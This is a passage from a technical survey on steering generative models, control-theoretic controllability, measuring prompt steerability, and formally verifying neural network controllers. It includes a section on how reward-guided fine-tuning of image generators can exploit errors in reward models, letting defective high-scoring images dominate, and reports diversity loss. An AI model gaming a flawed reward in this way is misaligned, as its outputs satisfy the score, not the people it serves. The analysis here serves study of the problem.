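Aaron Havens and colleagues developed this approach in *Adjoint Sampling* (2025). The base is normal, so its drift is linear and the adjoint has a formula. Shin and colleagues later achieved the same for image generators by changing the base. The program can also add noise to each finished sample many times and train on all the results, so it needs fewer energy calculations. It requires only the energy function and no example shapes.

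Havens and colleagues set up a benchmark for finding the *conformers* of drug-like molecules, the shapes in which a molecule is locally stable. One version of their sampler places every atom freely in three dimensions, while the other only rotates parts of the molecule around its bonds. The first version needs extra energy terms that hold the bond lengths near their proper values, because otherwise it could lower the energy by rearranging the atoms into a different molecule. The second does not need these terms because it cannot break bonds.

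Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo give a theoretical reason for preferring adjoint methods here. When they weight the training loss to measure the distance from the optimal process, the random error in the training signal is infinite for two standard alternatives but finite for adjoint methods, at least if the base density has a single well-rounded peak, as a normal distribution does. A successor, the Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler (2025), relaxes the memoryless condition to allow other starting distributions.

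A sampler trained without data learns only from the shapes it generates. If it never reaches a particular stable shape, that shape contributes nothing to training, and the loss does not show that it is missing.

### Reward errors and lost diversity

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that reward models can give high scores to images with obvious defects. Strong steering may exploit such errors, just as a planner exploits errors in its world model. The usual reply is that the control penalty keeps the generator close to the base model, which rarely produces defective images.

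The penalty gives less protection than this suggests. Suppose one in a million of the base model's images has a defect that adds 20 points to its reward, and these images otherwise score like the rest. Reweighting multiplies their odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so they would make up 99.8 per cent of the ideal output. With λ = 1,000, an error of 0.02 in the reward model's score adds those 20 points.

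Measurements so far are more encouraging than this worst case. In the 2024 experiments, training on ImageReward also raised the HPS v2 score from 17.9 to 24.5, so the gains did not come only from quirks of ImageReward. But both scoring models were trained on human preferences between generated images, and they may share some errors. Lee and colleagues say their redesigns do not eliminate the exploitation of reward models.

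Diversity is easier to measure. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein for 500 updates with HPS v2 as the reward, then estimated coverage. Coverage is roughly the share of the base model's images that still had a close counterpart among the fine-tuned model's images. The base model's reward was 0.290.

| Method | Reward | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 0.466 | 4.7% | 24 |
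| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 8.0% | 25 |
| Control in the last step, sixth-power penalty | 0.470 | 13.9% | 32 |
| Control in the last step, squared penalty | 0.413 | 37.6% | 32 |
| Control in the last three steps, sixth-power penalty | 0.422 | 39.6% | 65 |
| Control in all 20 steps, squared penalty | 0.382 | 26.2% | 345 |

At about the same reward, the method with a control penalty covered two to three times as much of the base distribution as the methods without one, but it still lost 86 per cent of that distribution. Even the most careful setting lost 60 per cent. The penalty slows the loss of diversity, and how much diversity remains depends largely on how much reward the developer asks for.

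Some of this loss would occur even if the training worked perfectly. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) shows that the tilted distribution can favour one type of sample over another for no good reason. Its example has two equally common groups of points, one more tightly packed around a horizontal line than the other, and a reward for being close to the line. Steering could simply move the points in both groups towards the line. Reweighting also shifts probability to the tighter group, however far apart the groups are, because the divergence does not depend on distance.

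They then trained a generator on handwritten digits and rewarded brightness. Adjoint Matching raised the average brightness to 0.176, but 18.0 per cent of the generated digits were now zeros and only 3.4 per cent were ones, which have less ink. In the training data, the rarest digit is about 80 per cent as common as the most frequent.

Beyler and Bach's remedy is to penalise control heavily early in the run, while the generator is settling which digit to draw, and lightly later, when control can only adjust the details. With this change, brightness rose to 0.180 with 10.5 per cent zeros and 9.1 per cent ones. Leaving the early steps out of the training, as Guo and colleagues do, protects less, because the same network handles all the steps and training on the late ones can alter its early behaviour. The heavy penalty also has to last long enough. In the test with two groups of points, ending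 it a quarter of the way through gave almost no benefit, because the groups had not yet separated. Beyler and Bach have tried the method only on such mixtures and on the digits, where a program can count the classes. For a generator that draws from captions, a developer would first have to find out when each important feature becomes fixed.

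## Controllability: which outputs a model can be made to produce

The steering methods described so far all search for an input that produces the desired output, on the assumption that one exists. Control engineers usually check that assumption first, because no controller can bring a system to a state that no input reaches.

### Reachable, controllable, observable, calibrated

A state is *reachable* from a given start if some sequence of allowed inputs takes the system there. A system is *controllable* on a set of targets if it can reach every target in the set from every start. A toboggan can reach every point of a slope from the top, but it cannot climb back up, so it is not controllable on the slope.

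Observability, by contrast, is whether the state can be recovered from the outputs. Calibration is whether the output matches the request. A radio with the wrong numbers printed on its dial can still tune in to every station, so it is controllable but badly calibrated.

### Kalman's rank test

For linear systems, Kalman's rank test settles controllability without a search over inputs. Suppose the state consists of n numbers and follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A is a matrix, B is a vector and u is a single input. Starting from zero, the state after n steps is

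x(n) = B u(n−1) + AB u(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0).

The inputs only determine how much of each fixed vector B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B goes into the sum. The system can therefore reach every state exactly when these n vectors are linearly independent, that is, when the matrix with these columns has rank n. Further steps add no new directions, because AⁿB is always a linear combination of the earlier vectors. A different starting state only shifts the result by a known amount, which the inputs can cancel.

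Take two rooms with one unit that heats or cools both equally. The states x₁ and x₂ are their temperatures relative to the outdoors, and neither room affects the other:

x₁(t+1) = a x₁(t) + u(t) and x₂(t+1) = b x₂(t) + u(t).

Here B is (1, 1) and AB is (a, b), so the two vectors are independent only if a and b differ. If both decay rates are 0.5, the system fails the test. The unit changes both temperatures by the same amount, so the difference between them halves at every step whatever the controller does. If both rooms start at zero, their temperatures stay equal, so the state (1, −1) is unreachable.

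If the rates are 0.5 and 0.6, the system passes. To get from zero to (1, −1) in two steps, the inputs must satisfy

0.5 u(0) + u(1) = 1 and 0.6 u(0) + u(1) = −1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives u(0) = −20, and then u(1) = 11. To make the rooms differ by two degrees, the unit has to cool both by 20 degrees and then heat both by 11. Reaching (1, 1) takes a single input of 1.

The squares of the two inputs add up to 521. Allowing more steps lowers that total, but never below 135. If the unit can deliver only inputs between −1 and 1, the temperatures never get more than 0.5 apart, so the rooms can't reach (1, −1) even though the system passes the test. The plan is also sensitive to errors in the model. If the second rate is actually 0.61, the same inputs leave the second room at −1.2 instead of −1.

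The rank test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it assumes unlimited inputs and an exact model. A system can therefore be controllable in principle but impractical to control, and the difficulty often grows with the number of states.

Observability has a corresponding test with a similar weakness. Suppose a sensor reports only the sum of the two temperatures. With equal rates, an engineer can't distinguish (1, −1) from (0, 0), because the sum stays at zero in both cases. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the sum for (1, −1) moves from 0 to −0.1 after one step, so the engineer can tell them apart. But an error of 0.01 in that second reading changes the estimate of each temperature by 0.1.

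### Steering many training examples with one set of weights

In training, a single schedule of weights has to steer every example through a residual network to its own target. Each example behaves like a separate copy of the same system, and all the copies receive the same control input, the weights. The ability to steer them all at once is called *ensemble controllability*.

The two rooms with equal rates were also identical copies with a shared input, and no input could separate them. A network can separate its examples because each layer includes a nonlinear function. Suppose the state has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and three examples start at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Layers that could only stretch, rotate and shift would keep these points evenly spaced on a straight line. A layer that adds max(0, x₁ − 1) to x₂ leaves the first two points where they are and moves the third to (2, 1). Other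 layers can single out other points in a similar way.

In *Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks via Nonlinear Control Theory*, Tabuada and Gharesifard (2020) turned this into a general proof. They used the nonlinear counterpart of the rank test, which also counts the directions that a system can reach by alternating its basic motions. A car cannot drive sideways, for example, but its driver can move it sideways into a parking space by alternating between steering and driving. Mathematicians call the new direction the *Lie bracket* of the two motions. With d examples of n numbers each, the brackets must supply n × d independent directions.

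Tabuada and Gharesifard showed that they do so if the network's nonlinear function σ, or one of its derivatives, satisfies a quadratic differential equation. The logistic function qualifies because its slope is σ − σ², and so does the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope is 1 − σ². The function max(0, x) has a corner, so it does not qualify directly, but qualifying functions can approximate it as closely as desired. The result holds even if the weights are restricted to two values, one positive and one negative.

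The result also depends on three further conditions:

- The examples must all start at different points, because identical starts always give identical results.
- Each layer must hold at least two numbers. Points that move along a single line cannot pass one another, so their order would never change.
- The network may have as many layers as it needs. The proof concerns a system in continuous time, which a real network only approximates.

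Under these conditions, a network can memorise any finite set of examples as accurately as desired. *Universal approximation* also requires the network to stay close to a given continuous function at every point of a bounded region, including between the examples. Tabuada and Gharesifard extended the memorisation result to universal approximation by using *monotone* maps, which never lower any output when the inputs rise. If such a network gives 3.0 at input 1 and 3.1 at input 2, its output at 1.5 must lie between those values. A fine enough grid of examples therefore limits the error throughout the region.

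Most functions are not monotone, but adding extra numbers to each layer allows any continuous function to be embedded in a monotone one. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues give a sufficient width, meaning the count of numbers per layer, of twice the larger of the number of inputs and the number of outputs, plus one. A function with ten inputs and ten outputs thus needs at most 21 numbers per layer. Tabuada and Gharesifard (2024) withdrew the smaller width claimed in the original proof in a correction to *Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks*.

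Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolation, Approximation and Controllability of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the condition on the differential equation. They prove that a continuous-time residual network using any nonlinear function with a bounded slope can send any finite set of distinct starting points exactly to any distinct targets. Such networks can also approximate any continuous function, though they measure this error on average, so it may still be large in a small region. Their examples show that, for control systems in general, neither exact matching nor approximation implies the other.

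### What perfect memorisation can cost

The rooms needed inputs of −20 and 11 because their dynamics were nearly the same. A network can likewise need large weights to match many examples exactly. Scagliotti (2021), in *Deep Learning Approximation of Diffeomorphisms via Linear-Control Systems*, studies networks in which each layer's correction is proportional to its weights. If such a network cannot represent the target function exactly, the weights needed to match every example grow without limit as the number of examples increases.

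Large weights let the network magnify small differences between its inputs. Scagliotti bounds this magnification by e^(C‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the overall size of the weights and C is a constant, so doubling the weights squares the bound. The network can then fit every training example but have no limit on its error between them, which is a form of *overfitting*.

His remedy, which the linear-quadratic regulator also uses, is to penalize the size of the inputs and accept a small error at the examples. With a suitable penalty and enough data, the expected error on new points becomes as small as desired.

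These theorems show that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them, and the networks may need impractically many layers. In practice, the theorems are mostly useful for making one explanation unlikely when a deep residual network fails to learn a task, namely that no setting of the weights could perform it.

### Measuring what prompts can do

After training, a user can usually control an image generator only through the prompt. A rank test doesn't work on prompts, so *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a black box and estimates controllability by sampling. The user chooses a starting state (such as an earlier exchange or an empty one), a set of prompts to sample from, and a program that measures one property of the output, such as the number of objects in the picture.

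The method first estimates the reachable set from one start by running the model on m random prompts and recording every outcome. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and the user cares only about those that turn up with probability at least p. The chance of missing one such outcome in all m attempts is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a failure probability δ, the user needs

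m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and in any case at least N samples. With 21 possible outcomes and both δ and p set to 0.05, the formula gives 118. It requires no knowledge of the model at all.

If a number of objects never appears in 118 pictures, the user can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 20 of the sampled prompts produces it. But even a perfectly obedient model falls just below this threshold when the requests are spread evenly over 21 numbers, because it draws each number in only 4.8 per cent of its pictures. Lowering the threshold p to 1/21 fixes this and raises the required number of pictures only to 124.

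To test controllability, the method repeats the reachability procedure from many random starts and keeps only the outcomes found from all of them. Cheng and colleagues relax the definition slightly, calling an outcome controllable if it is reachable from at least 90 per cent of starts. With their settings, this takes about 60 starts. Each start needs a stricter δ because an error at any one of them can invalidate the result. For 21 outcomes, the total is about 13,000 samples.

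### What the image generators did

Cheng and colleagues tested image generators on three simple tasks, using short template prompts.

In the counting task, prompts specified a white background with 0 to 20 objects of one of 80 types, and an object detector counted the objects in each image. FLUX-s, the best model on this task, had an average error of 3.52 objects for the median object type, while a model that always drew ten objects would have an average error of 5.24. The correlation between the requested and drawn numbers was above 0.9, so much of the error may be systematic. For example, a model that always drew two thirds of the requested number would have a perfect correlation and an average error of 3.33, and a user could correct it by requesting 1.5 times as many objects as they wanted. Results varied widely by object type.

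This task used only the empty start, so strictly speaking it measured reachability and calibration. It did not test whether the model is controllable from other starts.

In the second task, the prompt specified an object's position as one of the four corners or the centre. The models tended to put the object in the centre, and Cheng and colleagues report that location was harder to control than number. FLUX-s placed objects in all five positions, but often in the wrong one for the prompt.

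The third task asked for a given percentage of colour saturation. In the detailed results in the appendix of *GenCtrl*, FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, covered the whole range of saturation. That counts as controllable by the paper's own definition, although its main text states that saturation is not controllable. Both generators were poorly calibrated, with a correlation below 0.1 between the requested and the actual saturation. The number in the prompt would therefore barely help a user predict the result, but they could still get a particular saturation by trying many prompts and noting what each one produced.

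If an output is unreachable, the developer has to change the model or find another kind of input. If it is reachable but badly calibrated, a correction table or a feedback loop around the existing model might be enough.

### How far such findings carry

An outcome that appears in the samples is reachable, but one that never appears may only be rare among the prompts the experimenter chose. For example, a longer description might produce 17 apples where the prompt "17 apples" fails. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to other prompts, starting points or measuring programs. The detector also makes mistakes, for instance when objects overlap, and the method counts these as the generator's errors.

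Controllability depends even more on the kind of input. The correction that stochastic optimal control adds at every denoising step has as many numbers as the image itself. Large enough corrections could turn the image into any picture, so the only issue is how far the controller departs from the original generator. The same model can be fully controllable through these corrections but hardly controllable through text. Saturation is an extreme case of this difference, since any photo editor can adjust it in the finished picture.

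In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of input, first measuring how well people can steer with text. They showed each person a picture generated by a model and gave them five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model, so the target was always something the model could produce. Across ten image generators and 554 targets, other people rated 60 per cent of the attempts as unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

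Much of people's progress came from luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model reword each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. When the model had as many attempts as the person, its best result achieved 52 per cent of the improvement that people made. Letting people choose the random seed as well as the prompt made no significant difference.

In a second experiment with 500 people, Vafa and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the input. After the first prompt, a program altered the model's starting noise and its internal encoding of the prompt to produce two variations of the picture. The person chose one or kept the current picture, and the program offered two more. One version of the program had learned from simulated users how large the alterations should be at each stage. The table shows how much the similarity to the target rose between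 the first and last picture, and how often it rose at all. A network trained to imitate human judgements scored the similarity.

| Input | Ordinary pictures: gain | How often better | Tile patterns: gain | How often better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among variations of learned size | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

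On the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best method produced more than twice the gain that rewriting prompts did. The poor results with text therefore came from the input as well as the model. The experiment does not show how the ten generators from the first study would respond, and even the best method failed to improve the picture in more than a quarter of cases.

A model can also become more steerable merely because it can produce fewer different outputs. An image generator that could draw only one picture would get a perfect score for steerability. When Vafa and colleagues restricted another generator to fewer random seeds, people found its pictures easier to reproduce, but it could no longer come as close to pictures from other models.

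## Forward reachability: bounding everything a neural network can do

*Forward reachability* passes a whole set of inputs through a neural network at once and computes a region that contains every possible output. If the region contains no bad output, the network cannot produce one from those inputs. Engineers can use this to prove that no permitted input will make an aircraft's controller issue a dangerous command, which they cannot prove by sampling its outputs.

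### Enclosures and why they are too large

The exact set of outputs is usually too complicated to compute, so verification programs compute a simpler, larger region that contains it, called an *over-approximation*. If this region contains no bad outputs, neither does the exact set. The result is inconclusive if the region does contain bad outputs, because the network may never produce them.

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives limits of −1 and 1. This is because the method treats the two x's as independent, so the first could be 0 while the second is 1.

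A *zonotope* keeps track of such connections. It represents every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Here x = 0.5 + 0.5e, and subtracting this expression from itself gives 0. Weighted sums keep this form, so the linear part of a layer introduces no error and only the nonlinear functions do.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods:

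y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The output is 0 for negative x, rises with x until it reaches 0.5, then stays there, so the true range is 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, which gives a range of −0.5 to 1 for y.

The zonotope method encloses each neuron's output in a slanted strip. For example, when x is between -1 and 1, max(0, x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Part of the x in the two strips cancels, which lowers the upper limit to 0.875.

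*Linear bound propagation* also encloses each neuron between two lines, but the lines need not be parallel and can differ for the upper and lower limits of y. The upper limit uses a line above the first neuron, 0.5x + 0.5, and a line below the second, which can be any line s(x − 0.5) with s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, x cancels and y is at most 0.75. The same procedure gives a lower limit of −0.25. In a large network, the program finds good slopes by gradient ascent.

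*Branch-and-bound* splits a problem into smaller ones when the bounds cannot settle it. Here, splitting the input range at zero is enough. For negative x, both neurons are off and y is 0. For positive x, the first neuron equals x exactly, so only the second needs bounding lines, which put y between 0 and 0.5.

| Method | Limits for y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 to 1 |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 0.875 |
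| Linear bounds | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0 to 0.5 (exact) |

In larger networks, the program can split on a hidden neuron instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. If 50 neurons could go either way, there might be 2^50 cases, about a quadrillion. The method is practical only because good bounds usually settle a branch long before the program has fixed every neuron in it.

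### Networks in isolation: VNN-COMP 2026

An annual competition measures what these methods can verify. In 2026, 13 tools took part (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. A typical property is that changing a photograph's pixels by up to a given amount never changes the network's answer.

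A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each set of problems then receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so that large sets do not dominate the ranking. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The table shows the four leading tools and two others.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
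|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78% | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 53% | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46% | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, as the winning tools did the year before. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds once, without branching. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so most of the benefit of the more elaborate methods lies in the proofs.

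The 94 per cent figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because nearly a third of the problems concern two small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91 per cent of the rest.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends heavily on how many neurons can switch within the input set, and the number of weights is a poor guide to it. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Another group of problems includes networks in which an image generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network assesses the picture. These have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, and the two leading tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. On small vision transformers, with at most 76,000 weights but 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200. The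 input set can be very small. In one group of problems about cameras on indoor robots, where the best tools solved 99 of 100, typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, or if the problem was built with a known answer. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. It may have a better method for these problems, but it also received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition, and nobody has checked the extra 77 proofs. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

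Rounding is another difficulty, because most proofs assume exact real numbers but a processor rounds every result. Before 2026, competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both would be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly.

### Closing the loop

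When a network controls a physical system, its output changes its next input. A verifier starts with a set of possible states, computes a set containing every command the network could give in those states, and then computes a set containing every state those commands could lead to. It repeats this for every time step, starting each time from the previous set of states, including those the system could never reach.

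The system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with the controller u = −0.7x shows how much interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of reachable states. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. The true range halves at each step, because the controller reduces the system to x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). Interval arithmetic bounds 1.2x between −1.2 and 1.2 and u between −0.7 and 0.7, then adds them, which gives a range of −1.9 to 1.9 for the next state. This range is too wide because the method treats x and u as independent, although u always opposes x. After ten steps, the true limits are about ±0.001 and the computed limits are about ±613.

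Boxes cause further growth when the dynamics rotate the set, which engineers call the *wrapping effect*. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. Turning that box by another 45 degrees and boxing it again brings the width to twice the original. After ten such steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the square itself has not grown.

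Verifiers limit both kinds of error with richer descriptions of a set, such as zonotopes with curved sides or *Taylor models*, which combine a polynomial in the starting state with an interval that covers the remaining error. Verifiers can also divide the starting set into pieces and follow each separately, but if the state has 12 numbers, halving the range of each gives 4,096 pieces.

### Controllers in the loop: ARCH-COMP 2026

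A second annual event, a "friendly competition" without a ranking, tests such closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted problems from 12 benchmarks. Each system's state consists of 2 to 12 numbers. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP.

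| System | Numbers in the state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Airplane | 12 | Three tools showed that the controller fails |
| Quadrotor | 12 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

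In the cruise control problem, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tool must show that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The aircraft problem uses nine networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Every second, one network outputs advice to the pilot on whether to climb or descend, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically of an intruder during ten steps.

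A pilot can follow the same advice with different accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested two rules, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Under the first rule, both tools proved the system safe for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. Under the second, the system was safe only at 19.5. These results do not cover every sequence of accelerations, since an early choice also changes the later advice.

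The two hardest systems have only four numbers in their state. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property extends to the tenth second, so a verifier has to step through the control loop 500 times. CORA succeeded after reducing the range of each starting number to 40 per cent, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume of starting states. For docking, CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably although its simulations looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance between the two spacecraft. The rule is nonlinear because speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of squares of numbers in the state. JuliaReach proved that the system obeys the rule after halving the range of starting velocities.

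Quadrotor verification results depend heavily on the method. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges 100 times narrower than required.

The organisers used the same benchmarks in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut one pendulum proof from 40 to 14 minutes. The results also depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a single-pendulum controller meets its goal when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which assumes the controller reacts continuously, found a run in which it fails.

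### CLIPPER: bounding all the time steps together

In the one-number example, the enclosure exploded because the program bounded u separately from x. If it writes u as −0.7x and substitutes, it gets x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and makes no error. CLIPPER, a verifier that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present in *Closing the Loop*, extends this idea to nonlinear systems. It works as follows:

1. The program copies the controller and the plant once for each time step and joins the copies into a single long network.
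2. It replaces each nonlinear function in the plant with a flat surface above and another below, just as linear bound propagation does for neurons.
3. It carries the bounds back through all the steps, so that they express a late state directly in terms of the starting state.
4. If the bounds are too loose, it splits a neuron or the range of a state at some time step, and bounds the two cases separately. It chooses the split that should tighten the result most, judging by the gradient of the bound.

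Splitting a state in the middle of a run has no equivalent for a network in isolation. On two test systems, splitting mid-run made the final enclosure 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than using the same number of splits on the starting set alone, and took 15 to 25 per cent more computing time.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time steps. It solved ten, compared with eight for CORA, seven for immrax and four for CROWN-Reach. "Solved" needs some care here. Four of the properties are false, and for those a tool only had to compute the enclosures. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties, and the quadrotor and docking problems defeated every tool. (CORA and CROWN-Reach did verify the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP 2026, but in continuous time, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

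CLIPPER still reports each set of states as a box, which brings back the wrapping effect when a vehicle turns. It needed 865 seconds for a navigation problem that CORA solved in 265. On the airplane problem, where the state consists of 12 numbers, CLIPPER computed the enclosures in under 15 seconds and CORA failed.

### Why no program can settle the question for all time

All these proofs cover a fixed number of steps or seconds. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no program can decide, for every controller and plant, whether the system will *ever* reach a given set of states. This holds even if the plant just takes the network's output as its new state.

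The proof uses a *two-counter machine*, a very simple kind of computer. It has two counters that hold whole numbers from zero upward, and a program with numbered lines. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one (unless the counter is at zero), jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. Such a machine can carry out any computation, given enough steps. Mathematicians have known for decades that no program can decide for every such machine whether it will eventually stop.

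Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that performs one step of the machine. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their next values. If line 5 adds one to the second counter, for example, the network turns (5, 2, 0) into (6, 2, 1). To apply the right instruction, it has to recognise the current line, which takes only a few neurons. For a whole number n, the expression

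max(0, n − 4) − 2 max(0, n − 5) + max(0, n − 6)

is 1 when n is 5 and 0 otherwise. The network contains a detector of this kind for every line, and each one switches on the instruction for its line.

The plant then feeds the three outputs back as inputs, so running the control loop simulates the machine. The system reaches a state containing the final line's number exactly when the machine stops. No program can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it stops, so no program can decide reachability for all such systems. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough for the proof. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs may grow with the machine.

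Reachability over a fixed number of steps can still be checked because it takes a finite amount of work. From a single starting state, the program can run the loop k times. If the starting states form a region with flat sides, a network built from max(0, x) neurons turns it into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, and so does a linear plant. The program can follow all the pieces for k steps and check whether any of them touches the target. This calculation always ends, although the number of pieces may become enormous. Even for one pass through a network, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Repeating the check for one step, two steps and so on will eventually find a reachable target, but may never end if the target is unreachable.

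The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems. In the one-number example, every state between −1 and 1 leads to a state between −0.5 and 0.5, so checking a single step proves that a system starting in the original range never leaves it. VNN-COMP included 12 problems of this type, in which a network defines a region of safe states for a control task and the verifier has to check that the system stays in it. Each state consists of two to six numbers. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

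### Training networks that are easier to bound

Two controllers can perform equally well and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. ARCH-COMP includes a simulated robot that has to drive around an obstacle, with two controllers that each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, while each training update for the second took account of a whole set of states around the current one. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

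Shen and Chou, whose planner penalises plans with large reachable sets, use the same calculation to train the networks themselves. Bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so backpropagation can work out how each weight affects the size of the enclosure. For a network that predicts a robot's motion, training minimises

prediction error + λ log(1 + W),

where W is the total width of the enclosures over all predicted steps, averaged over the training examples after taking the logarithm. The logarithm stops a few huge enclosures from dominating. Because enclosures can be very large early on, training begins with predictions of a single step and gradually lengthens them, while the uncertainty in the starting state shrinks from a larger value to the intended one.

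Shen and Chou tested this on a pushing task and a quadrotor, for both motion models and controllers. The enclosures became substantially tighter, while prediction and tracking were only slightly worse. But when they extended the quadrotor runs to five times the original length, the continuous-time enclosures became infinite in 42 per cent of runs. Dividing the ranges of the quadrotor's three angles reduced this to 24 per cent.

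They also ran the verifier on larger systems. For six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, the position enclosures over 100 steps were on average 1.37 times as large as the region covered by 100,000 simulated runs. A ten-joint arm has only 40 state variables, but the enclosure for its hand was 1.8 times as wide as the simulated region in one direction and twice as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces lowered these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4.

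For image classifiers, the loss of accuracy is much larger. VNN-COMP includes networks trained with such bounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. One network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified its answer on 66 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range, classified 57 per cent correctly, and its answer was certified on 35 per cent.

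## Safety filters: overriding a controller before failure is unavoidable

Verifiers can prove some small controllers safe before they run, but many learned controllers are too large for that, or change too often. A *safety filter* protects the plant without such a proof. It is a program that checks each input the controller proposes before it reaches the plant, and replaces the input only when failure is about to become unavoidable. The engineer has to prove that the filter works, but the controller can be anything, including a neural network or a person.

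### The failure set and the unsafe set

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The *failure set* consists of the states in which the car has hit the wall. Stopping from speed v takes at least v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 m from the wall, it is not yet in the failure set, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s or more however hard the driver brakes.

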